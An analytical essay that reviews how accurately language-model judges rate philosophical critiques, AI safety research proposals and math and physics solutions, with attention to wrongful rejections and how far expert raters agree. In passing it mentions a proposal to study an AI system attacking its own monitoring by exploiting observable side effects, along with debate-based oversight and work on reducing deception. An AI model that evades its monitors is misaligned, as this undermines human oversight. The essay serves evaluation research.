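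Lean would have handled the two disputed problems differently. Nobody could have proved the false half of the spanning-tree claim, but the solver's counterexample, once formalized, would have been a complete proof that the claim is false. A grading system that accepted only proofs of the original claim would still have failed the solver. In the algebra problem, Lean would have rejected every proof until someone added the condition that $p$ is not zero. A person would then have had to decide whether the amended theorem matched the intended question.

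## Arguments in philosophy and AI strategy

No program can settle whether utilitarianism is true or whether a chatbot is conscious in the way that Lean can settle whether a mathematical proof works. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* calls such questions conceptual, meaning that nobody has realistic access to the right answer or a method for finding it that everyone accepts, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Whether a chemical causes cancer isn't a conceptual question, even if the answer takes decades, because researchers broadly agree on what evidence would settle it. In voting theory, deciding what properties a fair voting rule should have is conceptual, while checking whether those properties contradict each other is mathematics.

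Much of AI strategy is conceptual too. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) hope that AI models will help people plan for advanced AI and reduce its risks. This work often can't be checked by experiment or proof, and they built a dataset to measure how well models judge this kind of reasoning.

### Why rate objections instead of conclusions

The judge sees a position, such as utilitarianism, and a critique of it, and rates the critique without deciding whether the position is true. The rationale is that people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree about how good an argument is, especially when they know what it replies to.

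Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism. Bob could object that our intuitions about trolley cases, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several, seem to depend on more than the consequences. Or he could object that utilitarianism runs into trouble when the amounts of welfare are infinite. Supporters and opponents can probably agree that the trolley objection is more central but relies on intuition, and that the infinity objection is harder to dispute. They can also agree that the infinity objection is nearly irrelevant if Alice has defended utilitarianism only for finite cases. The dataset's creators support the approach by pointing out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but both sides often recognise the same arguments as important.

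The paper's version of the dataset has 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. The positions come mostly from books, magazines, blogs and forums, and language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated 946 critiques, and five other people added 512 ratings between them. A short position and critique took 5 to 15 minutes to rate. By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, and Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques.

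According to the team's November 2025 release note, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, only a small minority of the items in the early data concerned AI safety or decision theory, so the early results are mainly about philosophy and politics.

### What the ratings measure

Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1. Centrality measures how much the position depends on the claims the critique attacks, and strength measures how far the critique refutes them. Raters also score how much of the critique is true, how clear it is, how much of it is padding and whether it sticks to a single issue. For the overall score, they multiply centrality by strength, then adjust for things like insight and errors.

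In the rubric's example of centrality, someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and that either would make Z true, so Z has a 75% chance. A critique that disproves X lowers the chance of Z to 50%. This removes a third of the original 75%, so the critique's centrality is about 1/3.

A critique can also be correct but irrelevant. In one example from the rubric, the position is that AI agents are potentially very dangerous because they can remember everything, and the critic describes an agent that remembers a lot and isn't very dangerous. This would refute the claim that perfect memory always makes an agent dangerous, but the position was only that it can. Such a critique has fairly high strength and very low centrality.

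To compare a judge with an expert, the team mainly looks at how the two rank critiques of the same position. If the expert's overall ratings are $r_i > r_j$, the judge's loss on that pair is

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the judge also prefers } i \\ (r_i - r_j)/2 & \text{if the judge rates them equally} \\ r_i - r_j & \text{if the judge prefers } j \end{cases}$$

The ranking error is the average loss over all pairs of critiques for a position, averaged again over positions. Suppose an expert rates three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and a judge rates them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The judge has reversed the best two, for a loss of 0.4 (0.9 − 0.5). It ordered the other two pairs correctly, so the error for this position is 0.4/3, or about 0.13. If it had reversed only the critiques rated 0.5 and 0.4, the error would have been about 0.03. That error should be small because experts can't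 rate reliably to a tenth of a point.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset is an argument that claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline".
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

*More Bad News for the Logical Autonomy of Ethics* (Nelson, 2020) explains that many philosophers since David Hume in the eighteenth century have thought that an "ought" cannot be deduced from an "is". The stock reply to an apparent counterexample is that its premises already contained a hidden "ought". One critique in the dataset applies this reply to the statement of what Aunt Dahlia believes, because that statement contains the word "ought".

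Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. The statement is a report of what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks that nobody morally ought to do anything can consistently accept it, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. The word "ought" occurs only inside the belief, and accepting the statement doesn't require accepting the belief.

Another critique accepts that report but objects to the claim that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. For the argument to work, that claim has to mean, among other things, that whenever she thinks people ought to do something, they ought to do it. This is a moral claim, so the person who rejects all morality can't accept it once they know that she has moral beliefs. The experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

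Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 rated the stock objection 0.9. In its written reasoning, the model observed that the premise is grammatically a description of someone's belief, which should have stopped it from endorsing the objection. But it then asserted that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and gave the objection full marks for correctness. The team calls this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict after little reasoning. Showing models worked examples first made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures.

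Opus 4 correctly judged that the argument fails but misidentified where. A judge that only had to pass or fail the argument would have reached the correct verdict. But a step scorer that made the same mistake would have marked a sound premise as an error, and anyone using its feedback to repair the argument would have started by revising that premise.

The experts' ratings can also be disputed. Nelson has argued that one can use the notion of truth to build valid arguments from non-moral premises to moral conclusions. Pigden (2026), in a conference talk, replied that this depends on what truth is. If calling a sentence true amounts to asserting it, such an argument is valid, but its premises then use the word "ought" as well as mentioning it. On a different theory of truth, the argument is invalid without an added premise that contains an "ought".

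If the second theory is right, the critique that the experts rated almost perfect makes a mistake when it begins by granting that the argument is valid. The first theory makes the stock objection look slightly more plausible, because the quoted "ought" does matter once Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are all true. But the objection still doesn't merit a score of 0.9, because the critique that raises it places the error in the report of her belief and never mentions the premise that turns the report into a moral claim.

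### Being too generous to critics

The studies in earlier sections often found that judges were too lenient. But when the text under review is a criticism, a lenient judge is too harsh on the reasoning being criticized, because it accepts claims of errors that aren't there.

Misjudged objections matter wherever one model criticises another's work and a third decides which is right. One long-standing proposal for supervising advanced AI has models debate each other in front of a judge. If the judge overrates fluent but worthless objections, a sound argument can lose just because the other model objected to it. The judge may also underrate a good objection, in which case it accepts a flawed position and rejects the critic's correct reasoning.

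Sometimes, though, a judge that overrates a worthless critique is exaggerating an objection that is true but hardly affects the position, as in the example about memory. This is a milder mistake than condemning a sound step, but the dataset's main results don't separate the two.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had the lowest ranking error of the models in the paper, at 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Random ratings should reverse about half the pairs, so a judge that reversed every pair would score about 0.346. GPT-5 therefore got about 23% of the ranking wrong, with large differences counting more than small ones. Opus 4 scored 0.099 despite its trouble with Aunt Dahlia, GPT-4o scored 0.146, and a few small models did no better than chance.

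Turning on the models' extended reasoning made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4 worsened from 0.098 to 0.112, both well within the margin of error. The team's best guess is that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. However, the instructions already told every model to think step by step, so the test compared some written reasoning with more of it.

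The ranking error also doesn't show whether a judge rates critiques too high overall. Absolute ratings appear to have been poor, since only a few frontier models had a lower mean squared error than a baseline that gives every critique the average expert rating, which is a bit over 0.3.

### Training a judge on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a later attempt to improve a judge with the same data. The researchers used Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, and had it rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without any written reasoning. Its rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each. For example, if it put 60% on 8 and 40% on 3, the rating was 6. They then trained the model to put most of its probability near the expert's rating.

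Training improved the model's ratings of bad critiques the most. One test set had 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before training, the model gave them an average of 0.72 and rated 29% at 0.9 or above. After training, it rated none that high. For 42 equally poor critiques written by people, the share rated 0.9 or above fell from 10% to zero.

The 29% overstates how badly the untrained model would do on ordinary bad critiques. To build the dataset, the team generated many critiques with language models and picked ones on which their best judges disagreed, along with some that those judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly, so the model-written critiques were partly texts that mislead automated judges. The selection wasn't aimed at Qwen 3.6-27B, so the effect may be modest, but it could explain some of the difference between the model-written critiques and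 the human ones.

There is also a cheap way to do well on this dataset. Model-written critiques are mostly weak, and the long ones that the team wrote themselves are nearly always strong, so a judge could learn to recognise the author. The researchers tested this by rewording the critiques, and the trained model kept its advantage. On one split of the data, they also trained for longer and tried Mandarin translations:

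| Version of the judge | Ranking error, English | Ranking error, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| Three passes through the data | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| Twelve passes | 0.053 | 0.055 |

A judge that had only memorised the style of certain English sentences would probably not improve this much in Mandarin. The judge could still be using something that survives translation, such as the length of a critique or the number of points it makes.

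In a separate small test, Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 when it reasoned in writing and 0.065 when it answered immediately. Modern judges are evidently much better at this than those in the original paper, and reasoning may now help more than it did then.

A judge can stop overrating bad critiques by rating all critiques lower. This is unlikely to be the full explanation here, because the ranking error also fell, and lowering every rating equally would leave the ranking unchanged. But the published breakdown covers only the worthless critiques. It would be useful to know how the trained model rates good ones, particularly those that make a point absent from the training data.

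### How far the experts agree

All these errors are disagreements with expert ratings, which stand in for ground truth because nobody can re-derive the right answer the way the physics auditors did. How much a "false rejection" means therefore depends on how far the experts agree, and why.

As a first indication, the table shows how much the overlapping ratings differ from Cooper's first ratings. The difference is a weighted average across the seven scores, with half the weight on the overall score.

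| Second rater | Critiques | Second rater's difference from Cooper | GPT-5's difference from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The human raters were closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was, but not by a huge margin. Two experts working alone differed two thirds to four fifths as much as the model and the expert did.

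To test the effect of discussion, four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Before the discussion, their ratings differed from the final group average by 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards they differed by 0.058 to 0.069, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5.

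That average includes each person's own final ratings, so everyone looks closer to it than an outsider would. With four raters, correcting for this would raise the final differences by about a third, to 0.09 at most, and the experts would still agree with one another far more closely than GPT-5 agreed with them.

Much of the initial disagreement seems to have been ordinary error. Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before seeing other people's, and the difference between her ratings and the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could also see ratings from the best automated judges while rechecking, but reported that they helped little beyond rereading.

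Other disagreements arose because people had read the text differently. One position in the dataset is a blog post by Oesterheld about probabilities for one's own place in the world. The raters couldn't agree on its main conclusion, which affects how central an objection to one of its assumptions is. Under the rubric, raters favour the plausible reading of an ambiguous position under which the critique does worst. This is a sensible convention for discouraging superficial objections, but raters who resolved ambiguity in the critic's favour would produce different "correct" ratings.

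The rating an argument deserves can depend on how much the rater is expected to know already. For example, one critique of the position that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby relies on the view that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. Many people find that view compelling at first, but philosophers have well-known arguments against it. The critique is fairly strong if the rater ignores those arguments and weaker if the rater considers them. The team tried to find a middle ground but didn't always agree on how much background knowledge to apply.

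After the meetings, the raters were within 0.3 of one another on all but three of the critiques that had caused large disagreements. One of the three was a critique of the position that only interference by other people can make someone unfree, so a lack of money or ability can't. The critic compares a person born without legs with one whose government removed their legs at birth. Both live under the same constraint, so it seems odd that only the second is unfree to walk. Four raters gave this critique scores between 0.35 and 0.78, depending largely on whether they shared the critic's intuition.

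These results partly support the team's main idea. In at least one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct still agreed closely on how strong the critique was. The raters conclude that judging arguments greatly reduces subjectivity but does not eliminate it.

Cooper and colleagues estimate that, because of this noise, even the best possible ratings would score about 85 out of 100 against theirs. The score is the correlation between the judge's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks. A judge that scored well above 85 would presumably be predicting the raters' quirks along with the quality of the arguments.

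### Raters with a shared outlook

The four people who rated the most critiques all work at Redwood Research, and several of them have worked on the same questions in decision theory and AI safety. If they share a mistaken assumption, discussion will increase their agreement but not their accuracy. The team acknowledges that other raters might have given different results. The obvious test would be to have a group such as Kantians or Catholic moral theologians rate the same critiques, but nobody has done this yet.

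I expect the effect to be small for Aunt Dahlia and larger for freedom or IVF, where the ratings depend on intuitions and background views. Unconventional arguments are especially vulnerable because every rater could mark down an argument from an unfamiliar tradition for the same reason.

Training makes this worse because a judge trained almost entirely on one person's ratings will also learn that person's blind spots. Checking the ratings against strong models, as Cooper did with her biggest disagreements, is unlikely to reveal a blind spot that the models share.

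### Reasonable instead of right

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that researchers should stop looking for ground truth on most moral questions. They surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference answer, often the opinions of crowd workers. Only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning within an acceptable range, whether or not it matched the reference.

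The argument starts from the philosopher John Rawls's observation that reasonable people can disagree about many moral problems. Combining their opinions doesn't produce a ground truth, because different ways of combining them give different results, some of which can be incoherent. Suppose a conclusion requires two premises. Ann accepts both premises and the conclusion. Ben rejects one premise and Cara rejects the other, so both reject the conclusion. Each person is consistent, yet a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

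Snoswell and colleagues would instead hold a model to the standards people apply to each other. Its verdicts should stay within an acceptable range, it should have adequate reasons for them, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. They put particular weight on reasons, and found no study that tested whether a model's stated reasons actually produced its verdict. Opus 4's explanation of its 0.9 likewise may not describe what produced that number.

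This standard would separate some real errors in rating critiques from differences of opinion. One position in the dataset is that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Four experts rated the critique 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70, partly because they disagreed about whether anyone proposing the policy would already have considered this objection. A judge that gave it 0.6 would be far from some experts but within their range. Opus 4 gave the stock objection to Aunt Dahlia 0.9, far outside the experts' range of 0 to 0.05.

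Consistency is the easiest part to check by program because the check requires no opinion about who is right. A model that gives "A and B" a higher probability than "A" alone has made a mistake whatever A and B are. Cooper and colleagues' index includes 567 hand-checked tests of this general kind. But a judge that consistently rejects all unfamiliar arguments can still pass every test.

Setting the acceptable range is harder, because unconventional views are the most likely to fall just outside it. Snoswell and colleagues suggest breaking moral reasoning into steps, comparing each step with what experts do, and covering many different moral theories, since there is no definitive way to choose among them. A judge could then mark a Kantian argument wrong for misapplying Kant, but not for reaching a conclusion that a utilitarian would reject. This would require experts in every tradition, whereas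 the conceptual-arguments dataset has depended mostly on one.

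## Proposals for AI safety research

A research proposal is also an argument that some piece of work is feasible and worth doing. Unlike utilitarianism, that claim can be tested by doing the work, but a judge has to decide beforehand. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models choose between AI safety proposals the way experienced researchers do.

### Where the labels came from

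Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. It read 93 human-written proposals from the company's four-month research fellowship, inferred questions that might have prompted them, and then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. One new proposal is about whether an AI system that attacks its own monitoring does better when it can observe side effects of the monitoring, such as delays. The team kept 45 questions with three proposals each.

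Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time alignment researcher). Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion.

Working alone, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, researchers who reported strong confidence agreed with colleagues outside the discussion 68% of the time. Misreadings, which discussion can clear up, caused 17% of the 129 disagreements the team analysed. Another 23% came from different expectations about how well an untried technique would work, which discussion can't settle, and 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently.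 In one case, a researcher liked a project as the simple first step towards detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). A colleague thought it merely carried out the question and preferred a less obvious idea, and neither changed their preference after they discussed it.

The benchmark keeps a pair of proposals only if one researcher, after discussion, scored them at least two points apart with strong confidence. This leaves 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores favour the same proposal 77% of the time, which is the human baseline for models to match. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the benchmark depends a good deal on one person's taste, as do the ratings of philosophical arguments.

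### Sixty per cent on 92 pairs

The team showed 19 models the two proposals and the researchers' rubric, and asked which one a particular researcher had scored higher. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 59% and xAI's Grok 4.5 at 58%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6-Sol 48%, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%.

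These differences are mostly too small to interpret. A judge that tosses a coin for each of 92 pairs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 5.2\%$$

so its score will fall within about ten percentage points of 50% in 19 tests out of 20. The real uncertainty is larger, because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. Picking the winner from a crowded field also flatters it. The best of 19 independent coin-tossers would be expected to score almost exactly 60%.

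The evidence that Fable 5 has some skill is slightly better. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest setting, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. Both rises come from the same 92 pairs, so they aren't independent. When the team asked models for their own opinion instead of a prediction about a researcher, Fable 5 stayed at 60%, while Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, both rose to 62%. Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell noticeably without the most repeated proposals.

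The human figure is also uncertain. Baig and colleagues limited how often a proposal could appear, and human agreement ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which surplus pairs they dropped. On the 52 pairs that contain none of the four most repeated proposals, the estimate for people is about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. The models probably still trail the researchers, but 17 points is not a reliable estimate of the gap.

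### Disagreeing with an expert

When a model disagrees with the experts about a proposal, that does not necessarily mean it has made a false rejection. The experts had to choose one proposal from each pair, even if both deserved funding, and they formed their preferences in minutes about work that nobody had done yet.

On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the other researchers preferred the proposal labeled as worse. Fable 5 chose the proposal labeled as better on nine of these (56%). The benchmark counts the other seven as errors, about a fifth of the model's total, although Fable 5 chose the proposal that most of the other researchers preferred.

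The models' written justifications are more informative than their scores because they suggest why the choices differed. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the justifications rested mainly on how well each proposal answered it. The rubric included an instruction to ignore this, on the grounds that all the proposals answered their questions well enough. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points across five leading models. There are only 18 such pairs, so the gain is about three pairs per model. Fable 5 rose from 31% to 47%, which is still no better than guessing.

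The judge's preference for direct answers could hurt unconventional proposals in particular. A good researcher sometimes responds to a question by explaining that it is the wrong one and proposing something else, and a judge with this preference will mark that response down. This would be the same mistake as penalising a valid counterexample because the task asked for a proof. However, the team did not check whether the proposals marked down for being indirect had challenged the question in this way.

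Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate. Giving models examples of the researchers' past scores helped only some of them. In their justifications, the models looked for crude patterns, such as one researcher's dislike of synthetic data, instead of assessing whether the project would matter.

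### Did the models undervalue novelty?

*TASTE* contains some evidence on this. The team asked five models, in separate queries, which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable, and which was more novel relative to existing literature. They then correlated those answers with the models' own choices and with the experts' choices.

| Model | Importance and the model's choice | Importance and the experts' choice | Novelty and the model's choice | Novelty and the experts' choice |
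|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Opus 5 | 0.83 | 0.07 | −0.22 | 0.39 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.74 | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.56 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

The experts tended to prefer the proposals that the models themselves rated as newer. The models could evidently see the novelty, but when they chose, they went by their own idea of importance, which the experts hardly shared. A model that had just picked whichever proposal it considered newer might well have beaten its own considered verdict. (Tractability doesn't explain the gap, since models and experts both leaned towards the less tractable proposals, to about the same degree.)

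These models undervalued novelty by the experts' standards. Four of the five correlations between novelty and the model's choice are close to zero, which suggests that those models were indifferent to novelty rather than penalising it. The fifth, Opus 5's −0.22, is only just far enough from zero to stand out from chance, since the threshold with 92 pairs is about 0.2.

It is also doubtful that any of these proposals were very strange. The team selected them partly for their similarity to human-written ones, which improved quality but, as the team acknowledges, reduced novelty. The rubric required judges to penalise ideas that added nothing to published work, so the experts may have been marking down unoriginal proposals more than rewarding daring ones. A judge could assess proposals like these well and still reject a much stranger one.

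*SoundnessBench* (2026) tests automated judges on the more basic question of whether a proposal is sound, and it counts rejections directly. With a standard prompt, the open model Llama 3.3 70B accepted every proposal that experts had rated sound, but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With an "aggressive" prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but also rejected 25.6% of the sound ones. These figures may change, because the appendix they come from still reads like a draft.

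The published scores imply that roughly a quarter of the proposals were sound. With the aggressive prompt, about one rejection in seven was a mistake, and only about 37% of the accepted proposals were sound. The prompt made the model a better judge overall but more likely to reject sound proposals. The figures don't separate ordinary proposals from unusual ones, so it is unclear whether the added strictness affected one group more than the other. Testing this would require comparing equally sound proposals that differ in how unusual they are.

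### How human reviewers treat novelty

Human reviewers are not a neutral standard for judging unconventional work. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Highly novel proposals got lower scores, which can't be explained by harsher reviewers because the assignment was random. Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, so the penalty for novelty does not seem to come simply from ignorance of the subject.

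That seems to conflict with *TASTE*, where the experts leaned towards newer ideas. Both findings could hold if reviewers like moderate novelty but distrust high novelty, since *TASTE* had filtered out many of the most novel ideas. The studies also measured novelty differently and covered different fields, so the contrast may mean less than it seems. Neither study's scores show which proposals deserved to win, and perhaps many of the highly novel grant proposals were bad ideas.

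In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) tracked citations to research articles published in 2001 across all disciplines. They called a paper novel if it cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to unlikely combinations. Highly novel papers appeared in less prestigious journals than expected and were less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years, but in the long run they were more likely to reach the top 1% by citations.

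If journals held novel papers to a higher standard, the novel papers they accepted should turn out better than the rest, and this result looks somewhat like that. But citation counts also varied more among novel papers. A group with more variation can have more members in the top 1% without being better on average, so the result suggests a bias but doesn't prove one.

The delay in citations to novel papers is the more troublesome finding for anyone who builds automated judges. Baig and colleagues mention other projects that measure research taste by counting citations or by how quickly they arrive. Suppose a developer tests a judge against the citations papers collect in their first three years. A judge that marks down novel papers will look well calibrated, because those papers are cited less in that period. By the time long-run citation counts reveal the error, the developer will have replaced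 the judge several times, and may have trained each replacement on the same early counts.

### What would have happened to the rejected work

A wrongly rejected proof is still there for somebody to re-mark. A rejected proposal usually leaves nothing to check, because nobody carries it out.

In December 2025, the *TASTE* team entered two machine-written proposals in the selection for Anthropic's fellowship without telling the selectors. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. The last-place proposal was to test which changes to the format of a model's reasoning, such as splitting a question into parts, made the written reasoning reflect more faithfully how the model reached its answer. Its rank is not evidence of what the experiments would have found, though the selectors may have been right that it was the weakest idea.

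The same gap makes it impossible to calculate a false-rejection rate from a funder's records. Imagine that a funder receives 100 proposals and supports 20, of which 12 succeed. The eight false acceptances are plain to see. If a share $u$ of the 80 rejected proposals would also have succeeded, the false-rejection rate is

$$\frac{80u}{12 + 80u}$$

and nothing in the funder's records reveals $u$.

| Share of rejected proposals that would have succeeded | False-rejection rate |
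|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 20% | 57% |
| 60% | 80% |

In the bottom row, the reviewers did no better than a lottery, since 60% of the funded projects succeeded too. The funder would see the same 12 successes and eight failures in every row and would get complaints only about the failures. This gives reviewers a reason to become stricter whatever $u$ is.

Occasionally another group carries out a rejected idea and it works. These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often good ideas are rejected, because they depend on someone being stubborn enough to continue or lucky enough to find other funding.

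Some researchers use later literature in place of the missing outcomes. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) scores a proposal by how well it matches later research. But a good idea that every funder rejected would leave no papers to match, so it would score badly and the rejections would look correct.

To check the score against human opinion, three graduate students with reviewing experience compared 60 pairs of proposals, each with one from a model trained on the score and one derived from a published paper. By majority vote, each side won 25 pairs and the other ten were ties. This even split may mean that the students could not tell which proposals were better, rather than that the two kinds were equally good. All three students gave the same answer on only 5% to 12% of the pairs, depending on the question, and three people choosing at random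 between "better", "worse" and "equal" would all agree 11% of the time.

When experiments are quick enough to run, this problem mostly disappears. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' strongest methods significantly reduced the failures, and a benchmark can measure that improvement regardless of what an expert would have thought of the idea beforehand. But deciding what deserves study is a different skill from finding a method that improves a known score, and it is closer to what a judge does in *TASTE*.

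In slower research, someone has to carry out an idea to find out whether a judge rated it correctly. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran such a test in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from a language model, to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper on it. Other experts had reviewed the ideas beforehand, and reviewers then scored the finished papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, so the first reviewers had overrated the model's ideas. Because the assignment was random, an idea could be tested without a reviewer's approval. Testing the 43 ideas took more than 4,300 hours of expert work, and the final assessments still depended on reviewers' opinions.

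## What the cases share and where they differ

Researchers tested the judges in all eight cases against an outside reference, which ranged from a physics answer anyone can rederive to the preferences of ten researchers. The table lists the cases roughly from the firmest ground truth to the weakest. Its physics exam row covers the Durham tests, reported in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026).

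| Case | Ground truth | Who supplied it | Wrongly rejected | Wrongly accepted | How the errors came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics benchmarks | Answers derived again | Physicists | Equivalent formulas; right answers that contradicted a wrong key | Not examined on four of the six benchmarks | Low scores clashed with physicists' experience |
| Answers without a key | Keys hidden from the judge | Benchmark authors, finance professionals, a database | Right answers the judge could not reach itself | Coherent wrong answers | Comparison with the hidden key |
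| Physics exams | Human marks | Three markers for school and textbook questions | Rounded values, estimates, work that contradicted a false solution | Plausible wrong numbers | Comparison with human marks |
| Student and unusual solutions | Expert marks; solutions built to be correct | Exam markers, researchers | Valid steps on an unusual route | Work with gaps or uncorrected mistakes | Re-marking; changing only the route |
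| Step scorers | Labels on each step | Human annotators | Correct solutions to hard problems | Flawed steps | Tests on human-labelled solutions |
| University proofs | Expert marks | 48 specialists | A small share of sound proofs | A large share of flawed proofs | Comparison with expert marks |
| Philosophy and strategy | Ratings of critiques | One main rater and five others | Sound premises under a bad objection | Stock objections | Comparison with expert ratings |
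| Safety proposals | Preferences, without outcomes | Ten researchers | No confirmed case | Unsound proposals, in a related test | Disagreement with the researchers |

The physics investigation was the only one that began with a suspicion that judges were too harsh. In the other cases, researchers set out to measure accuracy in general and found false rejections among the other errors. In the last row, nobody can say whether a disagreement is an error.

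The ground truth can also depend on an automated judge. Zhou and colleagues used several matching programs, then two language models, to decide which solutions agreed with the answer keys. One of those models, Qwen2.5-72B, was also one of the judges being tested, although it was given the answer key only when helping to establish the ground truth.

### Five causes

In most of these cases, the judge compared the work with an expectation and marked a difference as a mistake. The cases differ in where the expectation came from, and a single rejection can have more than one cause.

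Crude matching of form caused most of the grader errors in the physics audit and is the easiest cause to remove. A language model can usually recognize when two formulas written differently are equal. But its instructions can reintroduce the problem, as the rule about boxed answers did in the quantum field theory test. Language models are sometimes too rigid even without such a rule. All five Durham models marked wrong an answer that differed from the official one only by rounding.

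A wrong or narrow reference is the cause in three cases: the bad physics keys, the programming tests that require a particular function name, and the harm done by false solutions at Durham. DeepSeek-V3.2 made those false solutions by changing one thing in each official answer, such as its sign or its size by a factor of ten. The change had to be unmistakable, so a judge that worked through the physics had a fair chance of noticing it. Using a stronger judge does not remove this cause and may make it worse, since GPT-5 followed false references much more closely than GPT-4o did.

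Some judges reject a correct answer because they solved the problem wrongly themselves. Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens by having another model read GPT-4o's explanations. On hard problems, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1% of its false rejections. The other 61% have a different cause, unless the checking model missed some mistakes.

The automatic labels used to train step scorers have a similar weakness. *SCAN* (2025) attributes it mainly to the limits of the model that completes the solutions.

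Stronger judges make fewer of these mistakes, but only on problems that are not too hard for them. On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, Zhou and colleagues found that judging accuracy rose almost linearly with the judge's own ability to solve them. On hard problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing at random. Some hard problems become medium ones for a better model, but a better model does not help when the judge lacks data, as in the solar-cell questions.

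The evidence on unfamiliarity is less consistent. The clearest support comes from Li and colleagues, who changed only the route of a solution and found that judges became less accurate. Yeadon and colleagues found that human markers gave machine-written and student essays almost identical averages (66.4 and 66.2), while models generally marked the machine-written ones lower. If the models simply favoured text like their own, they should have been generous to those essays. *QEDBENCH* found almost no favouritism between models of the same family on university proofs. After allowing for proof quality and each judge's strictness, the effect was between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1.

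Neither result rules out a bias against unusual methods, because an essay or proof by a model from another company may be conventional. Nobody seems to have repeated Li's experiment with current judges, so it is unclear how much this cause still affects them.

An expected conclusion misled judges when a task required a proof of a false claim and when a physics question had no determinate answer. More capable judges may not do much better, since Gemini 3 Pro recognised the value of the spanning-tree counterexample but still deducted marks for it. Only different instructions, or a judge that questioned them, would have changed the mark.

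### Are false rejections more frequent where ground truth is thin?

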